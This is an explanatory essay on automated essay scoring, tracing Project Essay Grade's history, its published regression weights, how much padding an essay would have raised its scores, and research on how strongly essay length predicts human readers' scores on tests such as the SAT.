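# Essay length as a proxy for writing quality: Project Essay Grade and the gaming of automated essay scoring

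## How computers came to score essays

Automated essay scoring is the use of a computer program to give an essay the score a human reader would give it. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist and former high school English teacher, started the first such program, Project Essay Grade (PEG), with colleagues at the University of Connecticut in 1964. PEG measured features of an essay, such as its length, number of commas and average word length, and used a formula to predict the score teachers would give from about thirty of these measurements. Because length was one of them, critics of PEG and later programs have argued that a student could raise a score by writing more, whether or not the extra words were any good.

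### The trouble with human readers

Page began with the number of papers teachers had to grade. In a chapter for Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003), he recalled that one writing assignment could leave a high school English teacher with 150 papers, compared with 25 to 50 for a college instructor. He believed that students learn to write by writing, and that teachers who assigned less of it to avoid the grading held their students back. He cited a 1988 national survey in which 80 percent of twelfth graders reported writing less than one paper a week across all their courses.

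Testing organizations faced the same problem on a much larger scale. The College Board, which is responsible for the SAT admissions test, was grading hundreds of thousands of essays a year by hand in the 1960s and wanted a cheaper method. *An Overview of Three Approaches to Scoring Written Essays by Computer* (Rudner and Gagne, 2001) lists the costs: designing the question (the "prompt"), writing a scoring guide, training the readers and paying them, usually more than one per essay.

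Testing programs pay for more than one reader because readers disagree. The usual measure of their agreement is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. Page and his colleague Nancy Petersen put the typical correlation between two readers of the same essays at about .50 or .60 (Viadero, 1995, in the *Education Week* article *Making the Grade*). At .50, if one reader scores an essay one standard deviation above average, the other will on average score it only half a standard deviation above, where the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

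Squaring the correlation between two readers' scores gives their shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one reader's scores that goes with variation in the other's. At a correlation of .50, this is .25, so three quarters of the variation is not shared. Averaging several readers' scores helps because their quirks partly cancel out, but every extra reader costs money. Carl Bereiter, the education researcher who wrote the foreword to Shermis and Burstein, observed that replacing even one reader with a machine would save a substantial sum, and that research funding had mostly gone toward that practical goal.

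Most large testing programs ask their readers for a holistic score, a single number for an essay's overall quality on a short scale such as 1 to 6. This is quicker and less expensive than detailed marking, but nobody records why an essay earned its score. Bereiter warned of halo effects, in which a reader who has formed a good general impression rates an essay highly on every count. A computer program that learns from holistic scores has only the numbers to go on, so it will pick up whatever influenced the readers, including things that should not have.

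### Training a program and checking it

The basic method has changed little since the 1960s. Human readers first score a sample of essays. In the account Rudner and Gagne give of PEG, the sample was 100 to 400 essays, and the program measured up to 30 features in each. Measurement Incorporated, the testing company that now owns PEG, uses 1,500 to 2,000 responses for each question. A statistical procedure called multiple regression then finds the weights that bring a sum of the following form as close as possible to the human scores:

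predicted score = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

To score a new essay, the program measures the same features and applies the same weights.

Features come in different units, so researchers often convert features and scores to standard deviations before comparing weights. A feature's beta weight is the change in predicted score, in standard deviations, when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. Suppose essay lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and length has a beta weight of .20. The formula will then score an essay .2 points higher than one that is 100 words shorter but matches it on every other feature. A feature can correlate well with human scores and still get a small beta weight if other features in the formula carry the same information.

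The multiple correlation, R, measures how well the whole formula predicts the human scores. It is the correlation between those scores and the best weighted sum of the features, and it runs from 0 to 1. Two features that each correlate at .30 with the scores, and not at all with each other, together give an R of about .42. Adding features, even worthless ones, can only raise R on the essays used to fit the formula, because the fitting procedure exploits accidental patterns in those essays. A fair test therefore requires essays that were not used in the fitting.

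Page ran such a test with the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company that runs many large American examinations. ETS supplied 1,314 essays from its Praxis examinations for prospective teachers. Page's team tuned PEG on 1,014 of them and had it score the other 300. ETS had collected scores from six readers for those 300 essays and withheld them until the experiment was over. Viadero gives the correlation between PEG's scores and the average of the six readers' scores as about .88. The table in Page's chapter shows an average correlation of about .74 with individual readers. The second figure is lower, although PEG's scores were the same, because an average of six readers' scores is much steadier than any one reader's. A figure for "agreement with humans" therefore means little unless the number of readers is also given.

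Developers now tend to report a different statistic, quadratic weighted kappa, as Bunch, Davis and colleagues (2017) explain in *White Paper*, Measurement Incorporated's account of changes to PEG. It discounts the agreement two scorers would reach by chance and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The program is still expected to agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. Rudner and Gagne argued that meeting this standard is neither very hard nor very meaningful, because human ratings on state tests usually correlate at only .70 to .75.

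Their complaint concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Good prediction does not guarantee it. In an elementary school, shoe size might correlate at .70 with reading scores because older children have bigger feet and more schooling, but shoe size does not measure reading. In support of PEG, Page cited work by the psychologist Timothy Keith, who found that its scores correlated with objective tests and predicted course grades. This is the right kind of evidence, and more than many tests have, but such correlations cannot settle the question by themselves, because shoe size would also correlate with a second reading test.

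### Trins and proxes

Page distinguished between what a reader judges and what a computer counts, and coined a word for each. A trin, from "intrinsic", is a quality that a human reader cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox, from "approximation", is something a computer can count that stands in for a trin. Page's example in his 1967 conference paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, is the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by checking each word of the essay against a stored list of common ones. In a later article, which Palmer, Williams and Dreher (2002) quote in *Automated Essay Grading System Applied to a First Year University Subject*, he paired the trin of fluency with the prox of the number of words. Developers today mostly call both "features", which is handier but no longer reminds people that the two are different.

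In the 1967 paper, Page also distinguished between two aims a scoring program might have. Rating simulation meant reproducing readers' scores, without much concern for how readers arrived at them. "Master analysis" meant giving an accurate and deep account of the essay itself. Either aim could apply to an essay's style or its content. PEG started with the easiest combination, simulating readers' ratings of style, and Page said so openly.

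Machine translation had disappointed its backers after some fifteen years of work, while essay scoring had got further in a fraction of the time. Page thought this was because a translator has to account for every nuance of a text, whereas a scorer can predict the grade from a small part of the information in it. PEG at that stage largely ignored the order of words and sentences, which no human reader could do. The same paper sketches a "hypothetical complete essay grader" that would parse each sentence, work out what its pronouns referred to, reduce the essay to elementary propositions and compare those with a model answer. Page conceded that several of these steps ran into unsolved problems in linguistics. He hoped to include them eventually, but saw no need to wait for them before scoring essays.

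Shermis and Burstein defend this reasoning in their introduction by comparing scoring to measuring the distance to a wall. A beam of light and a tape measure work quite differently but give the same answer, so they see no reason a program should have to score the way a person does. This is a fair point for essays that students have written in the ordinary way, but it leaves out that a student, unlike a wall, may have a good deal to gain from a higher score.

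### From punched cards to state tests

The idea took shape at a meeting at Harvard in 1964, where researchers were using computers to analyze English for various purposes, including interpreting responses to inkblots. Page afterward sketched some scoring strategies in the programming language FORTRAN. PEG began that December. The College Board provided pilot funding in February 1965, and the United States Office of Education provided much more in June 1966.

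The first trial used 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, each judged by at least four teachers. Clerks typed every essay on a keypunch, which recorded text as holes in cards, and the cards went into an IBM 7040 computer. The computer's scores agreed with the teachers' scores about as well as the teachers agreed with each other.

That was not enough to make the program useful. Computers of the period were slow and processed jobs in batches, and few students had access to one, so someone would have had to retype every essay a school wanted scored. The government's interest also shifted elsewhere. PEG stayed in what Page later called "sleep mode" through the 1970s and early 1980s.

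Personal computers revived automated essay scoring. By 1995, Viadero reported, American schools had about one computer for every ten students, and tests were moving away from multiple choice toward essays. Page's group had by then resumed work, using essays from the 1988 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of student achievement. The survey's typists had already entered the handwritten essays into a computer. In 1993 the group added dictionaries, special word lists and several parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Page and a partner set up a small company, TruJudge, to sell the result.

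It soon had competitors. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which Thomas Landauer and Peter Foltz introduced in 1997, compares an essay's vocabulary with that of essays people have already graded and bases its score on the closest matches. Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric first scored essays commercially in 1998. E-rater, which Jill Burstein's team developed at ETS, combines counts of grammatical structures with measures of how well an essay's vocabulary suits the topic and how the essay is organized. In January 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *Essays get the electronic red pen* reported that ETS was weeks away from using its program on an exam for the first time, the Graduate Management Admission Test for business school applicants.

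Measurement Incorporated, which had built its business scoring student writing by hand for state education departments, bought PEG in 2003 and re-engineered it. Utah has used the program on its statewide writing test for grades 5 and 8 since 2009, according to the company's 2017 report, *The Engine Driving Automated Essay Scoring*. Connecticut used it as a second reader on a practice test in 2013. An online scoring service that opened in 2015 had scored more than fifteen million responses from students in California, Michigan and other states by the time of the report. PEG also came first in a 2012 competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored to compare scoring programs, though five of the eight sets of writing were paragraphs rather than full essays.

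Students are now as likely to encounter PEG in class as in an exam. With the company's classroom product, MI Write (formerly PEG Writing), students in grades 3 to 12 receive a score and suggestions moments after submitting a draft, and they can revise and resubmit it. Schools also use the scores to predict student performance. *Assessing the Accuracy of Automated Writing Evaluation in Predicting English Language Arts* (Zhang and Wilson, 2025) examines how accurately MI Write's scores on fall, winter and spring essays predict middle-grade students' proficiency in English. Elsewhere, states have kept human scorers for difficult responses, such as those that the scoring engine rated with low confidence on the Texas state tests of spring 2024 (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, 2024).

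PEG has grown from about thirty features to more than three hundred. In the company's own account, Bunch and colleagues say the added features made its scores more accurate but harder to explain. Outsiders have had little chance to check, since the commercial programs are proprietary. Rudner and Gagne noted in 2001 that nobody outside the companies knew which variables the programs used or how much weight each one carried. The exception is the first version of PEG, for which Page published all thirty features and their weights in 1967.

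## How the first Project Essay Grade formula worked, and how much length counted

In his 1967 paper, Page explained that his team chose PEG's features by guessing which measurable properties of an essay might correlate with teachers' judgments. Each of the 272 students in the first trial wrote two essays, about a month apart. Page ran the regression on each set of essays and got a multiple correlation of .71 both times, a match he attributed to chance.

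The program went through an essay one sentence at a time, counting words, commas, prepositions and so on, and then totaled the counts for the whole essay. It transformed these totals "in a number of simple ways" before they went into the regression. Page did not say what the ways were, which makes it harder to work out how padding would have affected a score.

Formulas of this kind are older than computers. Miller, in *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*, traces them to readability research, which tried to estimate how hard a text was to read. The formula that Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published in 1948 needs only two measurements of a 100-word passage, the average sentence length and the number of words missing from Dale's list of 3,000 familiar ones:

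reading level = 3.6365 + .0496 × (average sentence length) + .1570 × (unfamiliar words)

People had to count by hand, so researchers used as few features as they could. PEG counted by computer, without that limit, and used thirty. One was the number of common words, again according to a list of Dale's.

### The weights

With every feature measured in standard deviations from its average, the most important parts of the formula look like this:

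predicted score = .32 × (length) + .30 × (spread of word length) + .12 × (average word length) − .13 × (spelling errors) + .09 × (commas) − .07 × (common words) + … (24 more features)

The spread of word length is the standard deviation of the number of letters per word, which is high when a writer mixes long words with short ones. The table lists each feature's correlation with the teachers' scores, its beta weight, and the product of the two.

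| Feature | Correlation with teachers' scores | Beta weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | .32 | .32 | .102 |
| Spread of word length | .53 | .30 | .159 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 | .061 |
| Common words | −.48 | −.07 | .034 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 | .031 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 | .027 |
| The other 24 features together | | | .090 |

Essay length has the largest beta weight of the thirty measures, just ahead of the spread of word length. By correlation it ranks fifth, behind both word-length measures, common words and commas. The rankings differ because long words, varied word lengths and a low number of common words are all signs of a wide vocabulary. The regression gave most of their weight to the spread of word length, which left average word length with a weight of only .12 despite its correlation of .51. Essay length had no such near-duplicates, and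 its weight equals its correlation.

Together, the vocabulary measures counted for more than length. An essay one standard deviation longer than average gains .32. An essay one standard deviation above average on both word-length measures, and one below average on common words, gains .49.

The products in the last column show roughly how much each feature contributes to the formula. The formula accounts for .71², or about .50, of the variation in the teachers' scores, and in a regression that figure equals the sum of the products for all the features. Length contributes .32 × .32, or about .10, which is a tenth of all the variation in the teachers' scores and a fifth of the variation the formula accounts for. The three vocabulary measures contribute about .25, or half of what the formula accounts for. This division is partly a convention, since a few features have small negative products,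 which cannot be shares of the variation. The figure for length is fairly reliable, because a formula using length alone would also have accounted for .10.

Students were also fairly consistent in how much they wrote. The lengths of a student's two essays correlated at .55, and the three vocabulary measures correlated at .61 to .65. Spelling errors correlated at only .23, so the number in one essay was a poor predictor of the number in the other.

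Twelve of the thirty features were counts of punctuation marks, from commas to slashes. Another eight touched on grammar: prepositions, connective words, relative pronouns, subordinating conjunctions (words such as "because" and "although"), sentences that opened with a subject and verb, sentences with proper end punctuation, and two types of declarative sentence. These features were stand-ins, which Page called "proxes," for qualities that were harder to measure. In a 1966 article that Miller quotes, Page explained that he was interested in the complexity of students' sentences, but the parsing programs of the day were not good enough to measure it, so he suggested using prepositions or subordinating conjunctions instead. Prepositions worked as he had hoped, with a correlation of .25 with the teachers' scores, but essays with more subordinating conjunctions tended to get slightly lower scores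 (−.12).

The program could do all of this without understanding the essay. Shuffling an essay's sentences at random would have left practically all thirty measurements unchanged. No feature measured whether a statement was true or relevant to the assigned topic.

### What padding would have done to a score

The published weights can be used to estimate how much a student could have gained by writing more. If a student added enough filler to lengthen an essay by one standard deviation, and every other measurement stayed the same, the predicted score would rise by .32 of a standard deviation of the teachers' scores. Machine scores vary less than the teachers' scores they predict. Their standard deviation is R times as large, here .71, so the gain is .32/.71, or about .45 of a standard deviation of machine scores. If machine scores follow a bell curve, an essay at the median would move up to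 about the 67th percentile.

That is a real advantage, but it would hardly move a student from the bottom of the class to the top. It also depends on the filler having the same mix of words and punctuation as the rest of the essay. Simple, repetitive filler would lower the vocabulary measures and reduce the gain.

The surest way to keep the mix constant is to copy out the whole essay a second time. This doubles the length but barely changes the average and spread of word length and sentence length. The effect on the other features depends on those unspecified transformations, especially whether the program divided its counts by the length of the essay. Page did not give the average length of the essays or how much it varied, so the following figures are only illustrative and assume an average of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100.

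If the program did adjust its counts for length, doubling an essay would change only its length, because measures such as commas and spelling errors per hundred words would stay the same. Doubling a 300-word essay adds three standard deviations of length, which raises the score by 3 × .32 = .96. Dividing by .71, the standard deviation of the machine scores, gives a rise of 1.35 standard deviations, enough to move a median essay to about the 91st percentile.

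If the program used raw counts, all 24 of them double as well. Some have positive weights, such as relative pronouns (.11) and prepositions (.10), and others negative, such as spelling errors (−.13) and paragraphs (−.11). The 24 weights add up to about .30. If each count rose by one standard deviation, the total gain would be .96 + .30 = 1.26, and the copied essay would score at about the 96th percentile. But the counts would rise by different amounts. For an average essay, the rise in each count, in standard deviations, is the count's mean divided by its standard deviation. The paper gives neither, so the extra .30 could be larger, smaller or negative.

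The table suggests that the program adjusted at least some of the counts. Common words make up much of any student's essay, so a raw count of them would rise almost in step with length. Yet common words correlate at −.48 with the teachers' scores, while length correlates at +.32. Given those figures, the two features cannot correlate with each other at more than about .68, and a raw count of common words would correlate with length much more strongly than that. The program had probably converted the count to a proportion, which would also fit Page's own example of a prox, the proportion of uncommon words. The evidence is weaker for the other 23 counts.

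These calculations apply the formula to a hypothetical essay. The weights describe how length correlated with quality in essays the teachers had judged, whose student writers were not, as far as anyone knows, trying to exploit a computer. Once the weights are fixed, though, they apply to any text, including the same 300 words written twice.

### The fourth root of the word count

Later versions of PEG treated length differently. Leah Larkey and Bruce Croft, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts who wrote a chapter for Shermis and Burstein, tested eleven simple measures on essays from ETS. One was the fourth root of the number of words, which they took from a paper Page published in 1994. The fourth root of a number is the square root of its square root, so the fourth root of 16 is 2 and the fourth root of 81 is 3.

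Taking the fourth root of the word count makes each extra word add less than the one before. Going from 100 words to 200 raises the fourth root from 3.16 to 3.76, a gain of .60. Going from 900 to 1,000 raises it from 5.48 to 5.62, a gain of about .15. The last hundred words of a 1,000-word essay therefore count about a quarter as much as the second hundred. To double the fourth root, a student would have to write sixteen times as many words.

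Miller's reason is that a student can write only so much on a topic before wandering off it or repeating things. A root therefore fits good-faith essays better than a straight line. It also means that padding raises the score less, and Miller suggests that students who inflate their essays to fool the computer may be wasting their time.

That seems too strong for moderate padding. In the earlier example of a 300-word essay, with the same assumed spread of lengths, essays one standard deviation below and above the average have 200 and 400 words. Their fourth roots are 3.76 and 4.47, so one standard deviation of the fourth root is about .36. Doubling the essay raises its fourth root from 4.16 to 4.95, or about 2.2 standard deviations instead of the 3 for raw word count. With the same weight of .32, and if nothing else changes, the copied essay rises to about the 84th percentile instead of the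 91st. The root removes about a quarter of the gain from doubling, and a larger share when a student pads for pages.

It is unknown whether the 1967 formula already used a root of length, since its correlations are for features "after transformation". By then, Page's colleague Dieter Paulus had looked at curved relationships between the features and the scores, and concluded that much elaborate statistical tuning might be a waste of time. Length seems to have remained important. According to Larkey and Croft, its fourth root always accounted for a large proportion of the variance in the 1994 work. They do not give the proportion, so it is hard to compare with 1967, when length accounted for a tenth of the variance.

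### Which one is the computer?

With thirty features and only 272 essays, the usual statistical correction for accidental patterns lowers the multiple correlation from .71 to about .67. Page also tested the formula directly by fitting the weights on 138 essays and using them to score 138 others by different students. (These total 276 essays, four more than the 272 he reports elsewhere in the paper.) He then printed the correlations among five "judges", four teachers and the computer, under the heading "Which one is the Computer?" The table below condenses his figures to show how closely each judge's scores correlated with those of the other four.

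| Judge | Lowest correlation with another judge | Highest | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .44 | .57 | .51 |
| B | .51 | .61 | .55 |
| C | .48 | .53 | .50 |
| D | .44 | .59 | .52 |
| E | .49 | .61 | .57 |

The computer was Judge C, as Page confirmed in his chapter for Shermis and Burstein. Its correlations with the four teachers average .50, compared with .55 among the teachers themselves. Page called the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes. That is fair, although the computer had the lowest average of the five, just below Judge A, the least typical teacher. Coming that close to a teacher was still surprising for a program that ignored the order of the sentences.

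By May 1967 Page's group had raised the multiple correlation from about .71 to about .77, and he wrote that the newest programs apparently did better than an individual English teacher. The group also found it hard to predict which features would help. Donald Marcotte wrote a program to detect clichés and found them largely irrelevant to the teachers' judgments. But when Jack Hiller compiled lists of words and phrases that signaled vagueness or opinionated writing, essays that used them tended to get lower scores, as he had predicted.

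### Scores for content, style and creativity

Some critics accepted that a computer might grade mechanics but doubted that it could recognize originality. In 1966, Page brought together 32 English teachers from Connecticut schools to rate 256 essays on five traits: ideas or content, organization, style, mechanics and creativity. Eight teachers independently rated each essay on a five-point scale. The researchers then used the same thirty features to predict the combined ratings for each trait.

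| Trait | Reliability of eight teachers | Multiple correlation | Corrected for accidental patterns | Also corrected for teachers' unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas or content | .75 | .72 | .68 | .78 |
| Organization | .75 | .62 | .55 | .64 |
| Style | .79 | .73 | .69 | .77 |
| Mechanics | .85 | .69 | .64 | .69 |
| Creativity | .72 | .71 | .66 | .78 |

The reliability column estimates how well the combined ratings of eight teachers would agree with those of another eight. It makes the teachers look more consistent than they were individually. The Spearman-Brown formula relates the reliability of n readers to the correlation r between any two of them:

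reliability of n readers = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The eight readers' combined ratings for creativity had a reliability of .72, which implies that the ratings of any two readers would correlate at only about .24. For mechanics, the correlation would be about .41.

Page's final column adjusts for this disagreement by dividing each corrected correlation by the square root of the teachers' reliability. For creativity, that is .66/√.72, or .78. The result estimates how well the formula would match a perfectly consistent panel. Creativity now ties with content for first place, and Page concluded that the human ratings caused the program's apparent trouble with creativity and organization. The results support this conclusion for creativity, but organization still ranks last, at .64, as one might expect of a program that measured so little about the order in which things appeared.

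In his 2003 chapter, Page noted that ratings of different traits tend to correlate highly, as expected from the halo effect. A formula that predicts a reader's overall opinion will therefore also predict the reader's rating for "creativity", so its success there is not evidence that word lengths and punctuation can detect originality. The 1966 ratings did contain some differences between traits within the same essay, but the table does not show how much of the formula's success came from them.

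### Agreement in later versions

PEG's agreement with human readers improved a good deal after its revival. *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading* (Page and Petersen, 1995) reported the results of the Praxis test described earlier, and *Magic Marker* (Viadero, 1995) reported that PEG had predicted the six readers' average better than pools of two or three readers could. The relevant comparison was with two readers, because testing companies usually paid for two per essay.

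The next table compares how well PEG's scores correlated with a single reader's and how well two readers' scores correlated with each other. The figures for the later versions come from the chapters by Page and Timothy Keith in Shermis and Burstein, and all are for essays that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

| Essays | Two human readers | PEG and one reader | Ceiling for a perfect scorer |
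|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 1960s | .55 | .50 | .74 |
| National assessment | .55 | .71 | .74 |
| Praxis teacher licensing | .65 | .74 | .80 |
| Write America classrooms | .48 | .61 | .69 |
| College placement | .62 | .71 | .79 |

In every row but the first, PEG's scores correlate with a reader's more closely than another reader's do. Much of this advantage over a single teacher comes from PEG's consistency. When two people score the same essays, the inconsistencies of both lower the correlation. A perfectly accurate scorer would disagree with a reader only because of that reader's inconsistencies. The last column gives the highest correlation such a scorer could reach, which is the square root of the correlation between two readers if readers are equally reliable and make independent errors. PEG came close to this limit on the national assessment essays.

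The lowest figures come from Write America, which Page designed to resemble ordinary schoolwork more than an experiment. It covered 3,651 essays from more than 60 classrooms, where teachers set their own topics. The student's own teacher and a teacher from another state scored each essay, and neither had training in scoring. PEG's scores correlated at about .69 with the average of the two teachers' scores, which Page estimated was as good as having three teachers. In the more controlled college placement study, four readers scored about 1,200 essays, and the researchers fitted the formula on 800 of them and tested it on the rest.

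Keith also applied formulas fitted to one set of essays to other sets. The results suggest that PEG's weights work fairly well on essays from other populations, although Miller had written that they apply only to the population used to fit them. Scores from a formula fitted to high school essays from the 1990 national assessment correlated at .80 with readers' scores on essays from the Graduate Record Examination, which is for applicants to graduate school. The examination's own formula reached .86, but it was tested on the same essays used to fit it, which favors a higher correlation.

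Keith concluded that PEG was measuring some basic aspect of writing that carries over from one test to another. The Praxis candidates had also taken multiple-choice tests, and their PEG scores correlated at .47 with the writing test, .39 with reading and .30 with mathematics. That is the order one would expect from a measure of writing, and the readers' scores correlated no better with the writing test, at .45. But earlier in the chapter, Keith listed the ability to produce a lot of text in a limited time among the other things such scores might reflect. A formula that relied heavily on this ability would probably also carry over from one timed exam to the next.

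## How strongly essay length goes with human readers' scores

Human readers also tend to give higher scores to students who write a lot in a limited time. The best-known figures come from the SAT, to which the College Board added a 25-minute essay in March 2005. Two trained readers each scored an essay from 1 to 6, for a combined score of 2 to 12.

### The SAT essay

Les Perelman, who directed writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was an early critic of the new essay. In 2005 he told a reporter that anyone who graded the essays by length, without ever reading them, would "be right over 90 percent of the time." He had looked at a limited number of scored essays meant for training readers. Such a set probably exaggerates the effect of length, since trainers tend to choose clear examples of each score.

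In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (2007), the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw tested the claim on a much larger sample of 2,820 essays. They drew the essays from six prompts in the first three sittings of the new test and chose them to reflect the ethnic and language groups among test-takers. Temporary staff counted the words by hand. The essays averaged 290 words, with a standard deviation of about 82, and length correlated at .62 with the total score. The correlation ranged from .57 to .68 across the six prompts and from .59 to .65 across groups of students. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s had found correlations averaging in the .60s.

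On these figures, an essay 100 words longer than another scored about 1.3 points higher on average. Many essays didn't fit this pattern, including one of only 220 words that scored 11.

Length accounted for 39 percent of the variation in scores. This can't be compared directly with Perelman's 90 percent, because shared variance and the percentage of correct guesses are different measures. If scores scatter around the prediction from length in a bell curve, length alone would give the exact total for about 29 percent of the essays and come within two points for about 93 percent. Two points on the total correspond to one point on each reader's scale, and the College Board called in a third reader only when the first two differed by more than one point. So Perelman's figure holds up if "right" means within two points, which is close enough by the test's own standard. But that standard is easy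 to meet, because giving every essay the average score would be exactly right about 23 percent of the time and within two points about 86 percent of the time.

Kobrin and colleagues also examined students' belief that reaching the second page of the answer sheet would raise their score. The 84 percent who reached it averaged 7.4 points, and the rest averaged 5.3. Adjusting for word count narrowed the gap, to averages of 7.2 and 6.5. At the same word count, students who reach the second page have larger handwriting or wider spacing, so readers may have been responding to how long an essay looked. But the word counts contained errors. When a second person recounted some of the essays, the two counts were within two words of each other only 77 percent of the time. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect real differences in length that the counts missed.

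### Twenty teachers and 42 papers

Slides from the International Writing Across the Curriculum Conference's *WAC in High School Settings* (2012) describe a smaller exercise meant to check Perelman's remark. Forty-two juniors at an Ohio high school wrote an essay under SAT conditions. Eight college English instructors and twelve high school teachers scored every essay for critical thinking, organization, development, style and mechanics.

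| Length of paper | Average score |
|---|---|
| 51–159 words | 15 |
| 160–267 words | 21 |
| 268–375 words | 24 |
| 376–477 words | 26 |

Each further step in length adds less to the score, as one would expect if scores follow the fourth root of length, which Page later adopted, more closely than length itself.

Some of the teams had been trained to use the scoring guide and others had not. Length correlated with the trained teams' scores at .60 for high school teachers and .62 for college instructors, and with the untrained teams' scores at .71 and .64. The presenters recommended training on this basis, but 42 papers are too few to support much of a conclusion. In a sample that small, a correlation of .60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .36 to .76. By contrast, *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reviews two studies in which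 length correlated slightly more strongly with the scores of experienced raters than with those of novices.

The presenters also had their audience score two versions of a paper with identical text, one of which looked longer. According to the slides, a paper that merely looks longer will get a higher grade. The slides don't include the scores for the two versions, so this is more a demonstration than an experiment, though the claim fits the result for the second page of the SAT.

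### Why the figures vary so much

Perelman later argued that length matters so much only because the tests are so short. His 2012 chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, combined figures from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and writing assessments he had given at MIT. The more time students had, the less variance length and score shared. He also included a study of untimed essays for a first-year psychology course, in which length and score shared only 1.7 percent of their variance. The table compares these figures with those for the SAT, the Ohio papers and the first PEG trial.

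| Essays | Correlation of length and score | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, 25 minutes | .62 | 39% |
| Ohio papers, 25 minutes | .60 to .71 | 36 to 51% |
| Perelman's comparison, 25 minutes | about .63 to .77 | about 40 to 60% |
| Perelman's comparison, one hour | about .45 | about 20% |
| Perelman's comparison, 72 hours | .32 or less | 10% or less |
| Psychology course, untimed, 1,250-word limit | .13 | 1.7% |
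| First PEG trial | .32 | 10% |

The pattern is striking, but the rows differ in students, topics and readers as well as time. The psychology students were writing about something they had studied, and Perelman notes that length seems to matter much less when students know the subject.

Word limits are another difference, and they can lower a correlation without any change in how readers judge. Suppose readers reward each extra word exactly as the SAT readers did, but a limit halves the standard deviation of essay length. The correlation then drops from .62 to about .37, and the shared variance from 38 percent to about 14. If the standard deviation falls to a quarter of its original size, the shared variance drops to about 4 percent. Perelman points out that most assignments outside testing specify a length, and nearly all students keep to it. Some of the decline he found may therefore come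 from more uniform essay lengths. Measuring how much would require an experiment that varied only the time allowed.

PEG's .32 is well below the usual range for timed tests. The gap could be due to the first trial's students, topics or readers, which differed from the SAT's, or to Page's unspecified transformation of essay length. The 1967 weights probably understate how much length would have counted in a formula fitted to SAT essays.

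The figures also depend on the statistical method. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a model that predicted human ratings from only the number of words and its square. The squared term allows the benefit of extra words to level off. The model explained 53 percent of the variance in ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about .73. The figures also depend on what readers are rating. In a study of primary school writing from the same review, length correlated at .62 with both overall quality and a rating of meaning and communication, but at only .09 with correct grammar and spelling.

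### Is length a fair sign of skill?

These correlations don't show whether readers are right to give longer essays higher scores. Length may be a real sign of good writing, which Fleckenstein and colleagues call the "appropriate heuristic" assumption, or it may sway readers when it should not, which they call the "judgment bias" assumption.

Kobrin and colleagues lean toward the view that longer essays score higher because they tend to be better. The SAT asked students to develop a point of view and support it with examples, which takes a certain number of words. A student who has written three sentences in 25 minutes has probably not done that. The case is stronger for people writing in a foreign language, because finding words and constructing sentences takes much of their attention, so writing a long text at all is a sign of competence.

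Perelman objects to the task itself, arguing that outside examinations nobody has to write about a general topic with no notice and for no particular reader. An employer would not email an employee the statement "Failure is necessary for success" and ask for a well-organized response in 25 minutes. Real assignments have a subject the writer knows and an expected length, and within that length longer papers are usually no better than shorter ones. Most readers of modern English also prefer brevity. If a timed test teaches students that more words earn more points, that lesson will handicap them almost everywhere else.

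The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Length could be a fair sign of how well a student handles a 25-minute essay, even if such an essay is a poor sample of writing ability. In that case the readers are scoring properly and the test is at fault. It is harder to tell whether readers give length too much credit even when judging only how well a student handled the timed essay.

The figures that Kobrin and colleagues published allow a rough check. The SAT writing section combined the essay with 49 multiple-choice questions. Essay length correlated at .62 with the essay score and at .42 with the section score, and the two scores correlated at .73. These figures imply that among students with the same essay score, length correlated with the section score at about −.06. Any difference in those students' section scores must come from the multiple-choice questions.

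Students who reached a given essay score by writing more did only slightly worse on those multiple-choice questions than students who reached it by writing less. If length were purely a distraction, the students who wrote more should have done clearly worse. By this measure, readers gave length about as much credit as it deserved, or a little too much. The measure is narrow, though, because answering multiple-choice questions is not the same as writing.

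In the first of two studies, Fleckenstein and colleagues analyzed 2,389 half-hour essays in English by students at academic secondary schools in Germany and Switzerland. Trained raters at ETS had scored the essays. Length still predicted the scores after the researchers adjusted for the students' English grades, reading and listening comprehension, confidence in their own writing, and general cognitive ability. The raters may have been biased toward longer essays, but none of these measures tested writing directly, so the students who wrote more may also have been better writers than the measures suggested and deserved their higher scores.

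The second study was an experiment in which 84 trainee teachers scored essays with the same guide that ETS's professional raters had used. The researchers selected the essays so that length was unrelated to the ETS scores. If those scores were correct, any effect of length on the trainees' scores would show a bias. The trainees gave less credit for length than the professionals had. But if the professionals had been too generous to long essays, a long essay would be worse than a short one with the same ETS score, and the trainees would be right to mark it down. The experiment shows that the two groups treated length differently, but not which of them was biased.

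Kobrin and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which readers would use their usual scoring method on essays that share a topic and examples and differ only in length. This would show whether length alone raises scores. People would still have to decide whether explaining the same examples more fully makes an essay better or only longer.

### A scorer that only counts words

The strong correlation with length is a problem for developers of scoring programs because it makes their main standard of success, agreement with human readers, too easy to meet. Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein of ETS acknowledged in 2006 that a program that measured only essay length could agree with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they wrote. Perelman quotes this passage in his criticism of the whole field.

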